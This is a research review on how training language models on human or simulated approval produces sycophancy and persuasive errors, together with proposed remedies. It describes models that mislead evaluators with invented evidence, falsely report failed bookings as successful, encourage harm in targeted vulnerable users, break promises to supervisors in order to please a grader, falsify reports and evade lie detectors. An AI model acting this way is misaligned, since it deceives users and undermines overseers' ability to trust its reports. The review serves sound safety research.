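The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, using replies generated in advance for ten scenarios. Right after the chat, people rated the two versions almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product,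 was 64% with the first version and 23% with the second. The average purchase scored −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second.

The more truthful version lost almost no approval, but a developer could not have told which version was better from thumbs-up ratings at the end of the chat. The study also shows that a model trained to please simulated customers can lead real people into bad purchases. However, it used only ten scenarios, and participants chose from set questions instead of typing their own.

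The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 for avoiding invented information. Training on shopping conversations with the later ratings raised this to 0.50, while training with immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. Sycophancy fell slightly with the later ratings, from 0.685 to 0.667, and rose to 0.700 with the immediate ones. The model trained on later ratings also did better on the factual test TruthfulQA.

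Yao and colleagues found that even ordinary preference training made the Tülu 3 models less likely to give in to objections. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested usually gave higher scores to responses that corrected the user. Training on approval can therefore make models more truthful when raters know enough to reward the truth, or when the true answer is also the one they like.

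### Human evaluators with a few minutes per answer

An influential experiment with human evaluators came before the shopping results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

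The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other from people who had judged similar answers without a time limit. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
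|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. When the reward model was based on judgments of similar answers, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, up from 42.9% before and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

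The evaluators worked as hard on the trained models' output as they had before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models' errors were harder to catch. The question-answering model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the handful of tests an evaluator might try but failed the fuller set.

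The programming experiment used a proxy for human approval. The researchers lacked enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how students had checked code in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the same kind of training worked well with a better one.

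The later shopping experiments confirm the basic finding, on a different task, that approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. But Yang and colleagues found that preference training often did not increase sycophancy when it was part of a fuller training recipe. Although sycophancy and persuasive error are different faults, this result is a reason not to expect every round of preference training to do this much damage.

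### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Paid evaluators usually have no personal stake in an answer, but users do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence.

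In one experiment, most users rewarded sound advice, while a small minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged harm in conversations with them and behaved properly with everyone else. It still did this when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

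Two remedies had mixed success. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, hardly reduced the harmful advice. Filtering out conversations that another AI model flagged as harmful often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Adding safety data improved scores on these tests but did not fix the problem, so a developer relying on them might have concluded that the added data had worked.

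The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment can't show how many real users reward harmful advice. They acknowledge that one of their four tasks, in which users who took up a harmful habit were in a better mood when they rated the chatbot, was unrealistic. Wen's and Liang's experiments support the broader claim that training can exploit what raters fail to see, but they didn't divide raters into vulnerable and resistant groups, so they don't test the finding about targeting.

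### Warmth training without ratings

Raters on Chatbot Arena tend to favour answers with a positive tone, so training on approval may make models warmer even when nobody prefers a false answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth alone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

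The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

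Retraining alone doesn't explain this, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when the researchers trained them on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The warm models also kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability. But the two styles may differ in more than warmth, and the researchers checked only a sample of 50 rewritten messages.

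The loss of accuracy may depend partly on how developers teach warmth. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into harmful output. They reduced this problem by changing the training data to pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. Their work concerned safety, but a similar change might protect accuracy by showing models how to be kind without agreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

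### Siding with the grader

Besides warmth or a persuasive style, a model might learn the more general habit of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for this habit in four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

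A model that tries to help and a model that tries to get a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards help. To separate the two, the researchers used thousands of invented documents to teach one copy of a model that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They taught a second copy the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

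The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The late version's rate had been close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that learning that the grader wanted honesty made it behave honestly.

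The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leaders. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so greater deference to authority in general doesn't explain the shift. But the trend was clear in only two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

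The grader in these documents was an automated code checker, so the experiment can't show that human approval has the same effect. It does show a risk in replacing opinions with verifiable rewards, because a model can learn to focus on passing the check instead of doing the work well.

### From small models to leading ones

The experiments on approval show what training can do in conditions that favour deception. Liang and Williams chose tasks in which an unwelcome truth lowers the rating and the rater can't check the facts. Approval was usually the only goal, and Williams and colleagues trained until it stopped rising. Commercial developers mix several training signals and can stop earlier, so the rise of more than 50 points in false claims about products is not an estimate for commercial chatbots.

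Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Greater size could reduce the problem, because larger models can answer more questions correctly, or it could make wrong answers more convincing. The available comparisons give no sign that size alone removes the problem. Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters, and warmth training reduced accuracy in GPT-4o as well as in small models.

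The o3 experiment comes closest to the training of a leading model, but it left out human ratings and the safety training that might have corrected the behaviour. A developer could test the missing case by saving versions of a model throughout a real round of preference training. Experts with enough time and access to sources could then check a sample of answers from each version, and the developer could compare their verdicts with the approval scores.

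## Feedback from users of deployed chatbots

In the experiments on misleading answers, the ratings came from paid evaluators or from AI models playing customers and users. Companies also collect ratings from real users of their chatbots. These ratings cost little to collect and come from the people the chatbots are supposed to serve, but they may have contributed to one of the best-known failures in commercial AI training.

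### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

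OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) examines an April update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, alongside other changes that included memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

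An invented example shows how reward changes that look harmless separately can together make a model agree with mistaken users more often. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time before preference training, and the original rewards score a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeing answer. At an optimisation pressure of β = 4, training cuts agreement to about 5%. If a new reward signal reduces the correction's advantage to 0.2, training still cuts agreement to 16%. But if a second change reduces that advantage by another 0.3, the agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than the correction, and training raises agreement to 39%.

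OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the problem came from user ratings. Lambert (2025) suspects in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the thumbs reward was too easy for the model to exploit. Lambert also rejects the theory that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT flattering to keep people using it, and blames errors in training and testing.

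The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. Offline tests, which use prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

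The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could not have provided an independent check. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people would probably do well on it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B results were good. In an earlier statement, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

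### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a more controlled test of training on user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), they trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart emoji on an answer. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

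They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.7% |
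| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one message in 1,000, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

A separate reward model, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' comparisons, predicted the helpfulness scores. Han and colleagues describe the largest drop as 16%, but the percentage isn't meaningful because only differences between rewards are. If the gap of 0.25 were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the baseline model's answer about 56% of the time.

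Training on hearts mainly made the chatbot more cheerful and hardly changed the length of its answers. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking to it. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

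The heart reward model predicted approval very well. It had an AUC of 0.85 for distinguishing answers that received a heart from those that didn't, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The live test measured reactions but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra hearts came with more false answers.

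### Claude conversations that could distort a user's judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in ordinary chatbot use. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of what people preferred in HH-RLHF.) They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, searching for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse off:

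- The user could come to believe something false, for example if Claude confirmed that their family was spying on them.
- The user could adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, for example by repeatedly asking whether a partner was a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user could take actions that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude had written.

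A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values or what they do next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, not actual harm. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding help, and a more capable one rated each danger in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but those that people had labelled severe. The filter also discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, so the results are only approximate.

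Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort moral judgments and one in 6,000 to distort actions. But at the first of these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

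Where users' beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Users usually played an active part by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion, building on its answer and coming back for more confirmation.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

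Timing may explain part of the difference. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and potentially distorting conversations became more common over the same period. If all of them had come from June 2025 or later, and users had liked them no more than other conversations from the same months, their thumbs-up rate would still have been about 83%. Comparing conversations within each month would remove the effect of timing. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, though controlled experiments on personal advice suggest that many people prefer an answer that takes their side.

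The thumbs-up rate fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment because of what Claude told them. Typically, they had sent a relative or former partner a message written by Claude and regretted it. But the rate stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief.

This contrast partly reflects how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised actions that went against a user's values by the regret the user expressed, and people who regret following advice tend to give it a thumbs-down. They identified false beliefs by signs that the user had accepted them. The result still matters to developers, because thumbs-down clicks can reveal advice that visibly backfired but will often miss a falsehood that the user still believes.

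### A test with Anthropic's preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) favours distorting answers, using one that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They chose 360 invented conversations likely to elicit distorting answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches.

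The share of distorting answers did not change substantially as the batches grew. The preference model therefore gave little protection against distortion, but it didn't strongly favour it either, despite what the thumbs data might have led us to expect. This fits OpenAI's belief that its primary reward signal had limited sycophancy better than the thumbs data did. The researchers used the preference model only to select among answers, not to train a chatbot, so the effect of training with it is unknown.

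The difference between good and bad answers was sometimes small. In one example, an exhausted user with a report due asked the chatbot to decide what to do next. Both answers advised eating first and then going back to the report, but one gave firm instructions, which counted as distorting, while the other left the decision to the user. The preference model scored the firm answer higher, and many people would consider it more helpful, since it did what the user asked. The AI grader also sometimes classified answers inconsistently, for no apparent reason.

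### Who clicks, when, and knowing what

Most users never rate most answers. Anthropic warns that those who do may not be typical and probably rate conversations that went notably well or badly. Lambert attributes thumbs-down clicks to frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks the thumbs-up.

This kind of selection can make flattery look better than corrections even when people are equally satisfied with both. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, another 1,000 receive a correction, and 700 in each group are satisfied. Satisfied people click thumbs-up 3% of the time after flattery but only 1% after a correction, because those who were corrected take the information and leave. Dissatisfied people in both groups click thumbs-down 1% of the time. Flattery then gets 21 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, or 88% approval, while corrections get 7 and 3, or 70%. A reward model fitted to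 these clicks would score flattery about 1.1 higher, as if people preferred it 75% of the time.

Changes in who gives feedback can also look like changes in the chatbot. The share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may complain, so personal conversations would become a larger share of the feedback. Conversations about software did become a smaller share of the rated sample. But the potential for distortion also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase.

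Users also tend to rate advice before they know how it turned out. Someone who asks how to word a difficult message to a sister may give the draft a thumbs-up hours before the sister reads it. Users also rate answers to their own prompts, which John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, considers a probable cause of sycophancy.

Even careful users may not notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them too readily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with two chatbots, most participants couldn't tell the highly sycophantic one from the less sycophantic one. One participant said they had been too absorbed in the task to notice a difference. Yet many participants could describe chatbots they used in everyday life that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. If people notice sycophancy only after several inconsistent answers, their rating of the first answer will not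 reflect it.

### How developers used feedback in 2026

Human feedback is still central to training chatbots, according to Sharma and colleagues, although developers now often add synthetic data generated from written principles. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the study that it had not eliminated sycophancy. Its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they can miss a pattern that builds over a long conversation or several weeks. The company suggested studying such patterns user by user, but said reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because people often hand over their decisions willingly.

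OpenAI also uses feedback to find test cases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes a test for hallucinations, or invented facts, on cases that users had flagged. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the same test for GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October. The Astra card's alignment chapter has sections on deception, obeying restrictions and gaming evaluations, but none of its headings mentions sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it under a broader heading.

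Feedback used to find test cases requires less of users than feedback used as a reward. A user only has to flag an answer worth checking, and the developer can then compare it with reliable sources. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so these tests will tend to miss false answers that people found convincing.

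## Ways to collect feedback that favours truth

Paid raters miss convincing errors too. Developers can help raters notice more errors, combine their ratings differently, correct the reward model's scores, or replace raters' opinions with some other check.

### Asking about accuracy separately

A rater who gives an answer a single score has to decide how much accuracy matters compared with kindness or clarity. If developers ask for a separate accuracy score, they can make that decision themselves and choose not to let warmth make up for a false claim. People can make such distinctions, at least in part. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, for example, rated emotional support and useful information separately.

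Community Notes already collects something like separate scores by letting raters add tags to explain their ratings. Li and Bakker compared the tags on AI and human notes about the same posts. Among raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 58.2% praised the sources of AI notes and 51.2% those of human notes. Among raters with some objection, 24.0% called the AI notes incorrect and 22.6% the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI notes drew fewer unhelpful ratings overall, so these figures don't prove that raters found the two kinds equally accurate, but they suggest that the AI notes stood out for their sourcing and tone. Critics also tagged AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the program had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim, a fault that a single score would not have revealed.

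A separate question about accuracy can't supply knowledge that raters lack. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described validating chatbots as "objective" and "honest", so a pleasant answer may get a higher accuracy score too. Wording also matters, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking the same people again won't reveal the problem, because each will apply the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite survey research in which answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know". Without that option, raters who don't know have to guess, and their guesses enter the preference data as judgments.

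### Evidence, time and independent raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which kinds of help make raters more accurate. They had 475 people check 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini, at an average of about 25 sentences an hour. Judged against labels from high-quality human raters, individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

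The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

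The researchers then gave people ten different forms of AI help with the 280 difficult sentences. When people saw the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly and no worse on the others. With this help, accuracy across the full set reached 91.3%. As raters gained experience, though, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing whether the help works.

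Giving raters extra time may not be enough if they lack evidence. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one reward model learned from people who had judged answers with no time limit, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. Resnick and colleagues' raters judged news better after searching for evidence, but searching can mislead people when reliable reports don't exist yet.

Developers can also choose raters who did not write the prompt, because they are less likely to share the user's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce sycophancy, but these raters know less about what the user needed. A developer could ask the user whether an answer was useful and someone else whether it was true.

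### Rating after the consequences are known

In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, customers regretted fewer purchases when the assistant was trained on ratings given after the outcome was known. Delaying the ratings works because it removes an incentive for the assistant to raise false hopes. A customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction.

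Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether a television has a certain feature. The assistant doesn't know, but a third of televisions have it. Customers who rate the answer immediately give five stars for a yes and three for admitting uncertainty. Customers who rate it after the television arrives give a yes five stars if it was true and one if it was false, an average of 2.3, while admitting uncertainty still gets three. With these invented figures, admitting uncertainty gets the higher average rating only if more than 75% of ratings come after delivery.

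Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people suffer the results of bad advice. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what happened next and showed the result to the rater. In training, an AI model also played the rater. The simulation can contain errors as long as they don't depend on what the assistant said, because raising the rater's hopes then doesn't improve the assistant's rating. A badly mistaken simulator could still lead to high ratings for poor advice.

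The method also improved results for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. It did better than ordinary AI feedback, in which a model judges answers without seeing the outcome. In the study with human shoppers, it also made immediate ratings more informative. Among people who used the assistant trained on later ratings, those who were happier at the end of the chat tended to have made better purchases, while the researchers found no significant relationship among people who used the other assistant.

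Hindsight helps only when people can see the consequences. Shoppers in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a suitable product would never have found out. People can also draw the wrong lesson from an outcome. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold will usually recover and may rate the advice highly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations than a shop with a product list.

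### Weighting raters by their record

Developers can mix questions with known answers into the rating work and give more weight to raters who answer them well. In an experiment by Stinson and colleagues, using such questions to correct for each person's accuracy and overconfidence improved the crowd's judgments. Developers also need known answers to work out how confident the crowd should be.

Suppose ten people each give a claim a 70% chance of being true. If they have independent evidence and are well calibrated, we can add their log-odds, which gives a probability of 99.98%. If they all rely on the same newspaper article, the other nine judgments add no information, and the probability is still 70%. Stinson and colleagues found that adding log-odds made the crowd overconfident and averaging them made it underconfident, as we would expect if people's evidence partly overlapped. A reward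 based on the crowd's certainty could therefore be far too strong or too weak unless developers adjust it using claims whose truth they know.

This approach assumes that skill carries over from the test questions to the real ones. Someone with excellent general knowledge may still judge political claims by party, and a rater who recognises the test questions can take extra care only with those.

### Paying raters when nobody knows the answer

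Peer prediction is a way to encourage honest ratings without an answer key. It pays raters according to how their reports compare with others' reports on the same item. Paying raters simply for agreeing doesn't work, because it encourages them to hide unusual opinions.

Suppose raters look for flaws in AI answers and find one 20% of the time. A rater who has found a flaw thinks there is a 40% chance that another rater found one too. If raters earn $1 whenever their reports match, reporting the flaw earns 40 cents on average and hiding it earns 60 cents.

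The organiser can fix this by paying more for matches on rarer reports. Dividing $1 by the frequency of each report gives $5 for two reports of a flaw and $1.25 for two reports of no flaw. A rater who has found a flaw now earns $2.00 on average by reporting it and 75 cents by hiding it. A rater who has found no flaw would see a 15% chance that the other rater had found one, and so would expect to earn $1.06 from an honest report and 75 cents from inventing a flaw. Prelec and colleagues' scoring system for the surprisingly popular rule similarly rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

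Honesty earns raters the most here only if other raters are honest. The payments reward anything that raters notice in common, whether or not it relates to truth. If everyone called the shortest 20% of answers flawed without reading them, all reports would match and the average payment would be $2.00, compared with $1.25 if everyone were honest. Chatbot users already tend to prefer longer answers, so raters might gradually start doing this without coordinating. An organiser could detect it by having experts check a sample of answers, but that would require the ground truth that peer prediction was supposed to replace.

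### Training on approval from both political sides

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using bridging to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft note, and X's bridging formula would combine those predictions into a helpfulness score. That score would be the reward, so a note that pleased only one side would get a low reward.

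They warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are inaccurate, or settle on a bland style they call "optimally inoffensive". In an invented example, one draft says that official records disprove a rumour, and it gets approval from 95% of the side that doubted the rumour and 35% of the side that believed it. Another says only that officials have not confirmed the rumour, and 70% of each side approve. Bridging gives the two sides equal weight, so the first draft averages 65% and the second 70%. Training would favour the vaguer note, although it tells readers less. A false note that both sides found believable could score higher than either.

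Li and colleagues suggest countering blandness by also rewarding notes with an unusual style or approach. This could make notes more varied, but not necessarily more accurate.

X already uses part of this approach. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own AI note writer. One of its two writing models had extra training based on what people had previously found helpful. A separate model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and another deletes notes with poor early ratings. In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of raters' contributions.

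The system also predicts which posts are likely to receive an approved note. In its largest feed it skipped about 83% of posts, including roughly a quarter of those for which people had written approved notes. This saves raters' time, but a program optimized for approval can also learn to avoid subjects on which the two sides disagree. X's rules strengthen that incentive by tying the number of notes an AI account may submit to its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

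Some parts of the system check evidence, including one that compares pictures in a post with screenshots of the pages that a note cites. But Miller and colleagues judge the notes' quality by raters' approval, so their results can't show whether the notes are more accurate than human-written ones.

Community Notes still leaves many false political claims unflagged, even as AI writes more of the notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the November midterm elections. That figure alone doesn't show whether writers proposed no notes or raters withheld approval. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) adds that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.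 Because so many notes come from one company's models, the same mistake could appear on many posts.

### Subtracting a score for agreement

Developers can leave the ratings alone and correct the reward model. Shapira and colleagues calculated the penalty needed to stop training from increasing sycophancy, but using it requires a way to recognise sycophantic answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads another model's internal activity, on answers labelled as sycophantic or not. They then used

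new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score,

and set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt.

To test the new reward, the researchers asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems. The user either said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. The researchers chose the answer with the highest reward from batches of up to 32, and GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion had made the feedback more positive. An impartial chatbot would be about equally positive whichever opinion the user gave. Larger batches widened the gap in positivity between feedback on liked and disliked poems under the original reward, but narrowed it when the penalty was added.

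This experiment measured flattery rather than accuracy, because a poem has no correct verdict. The researchers used the new reward to select among finished answers, not to train the chatbot. Their method needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which outsiders rarely have, and they cite evidence that probes can be brittle. They also describe an earlier attempt by other researchers to reduce sycophancy by training models on answers that were correct regardless of the user's opinion. This cut sycophancy by an average of 20% on one set of survey questions but did not help on questions about philosophy or politics.

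### How models learn to evade a detector

A model penalised for behaviour that a detector catches can improve its score by stopping the behaviour or by finding a form of it that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which happens with lies. They created about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on 5% of them. In their simulated ratings, a truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2.

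If the detector caught a random share d of lies, the average lie would score 2 − 3d, so honesty would score higher than lying whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies. But a detector's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and a model that learns to tell only the lies the detector misses can score 2 every time.

Optimisation pressure makes this worse, so a penalty can seem to work early in training and fail later. In an invented example, 50% of a model's answers before training are truthful, 45% are lies that the detector catches and 5% are lies that it misses. If training changes the probabilities according to the same exponential formula as in RLHF, light pressure (β = 1) cuts lying from 50% to 28%, but lying rises to 43% at β = 2 and 85% at β = 4, when nearly all of it is undetected. If the detector missed one lie in 100 instead of one in ten, lying would be only 35% at β =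 4.

Cundy and Gleave found a similar pattern. Some models trained with reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time while evading the lie detector. The same training produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. Models trained with direct preference optimisation lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. This method uses existing pairs of answers, so the model has less opportunity to discover new lies that evade the detector. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and had already had some honesty training, so a larger model might need a better detector or a stronger penalty.

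### Checks that don't depend on opinion

Verifiable rewards don't depend on what raters like. A model can't raise its score on a unit test, for example, by flattering the user. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) lists known answers, unit tests and formal checkers as sources of such rewards, and reports that they have led to large gains in mathematical reasoning and programming.

A program may still pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, as some did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It is much harder to get an invalid proof past a formal checker, but someone still has to make sure the formal statement matches the original question.

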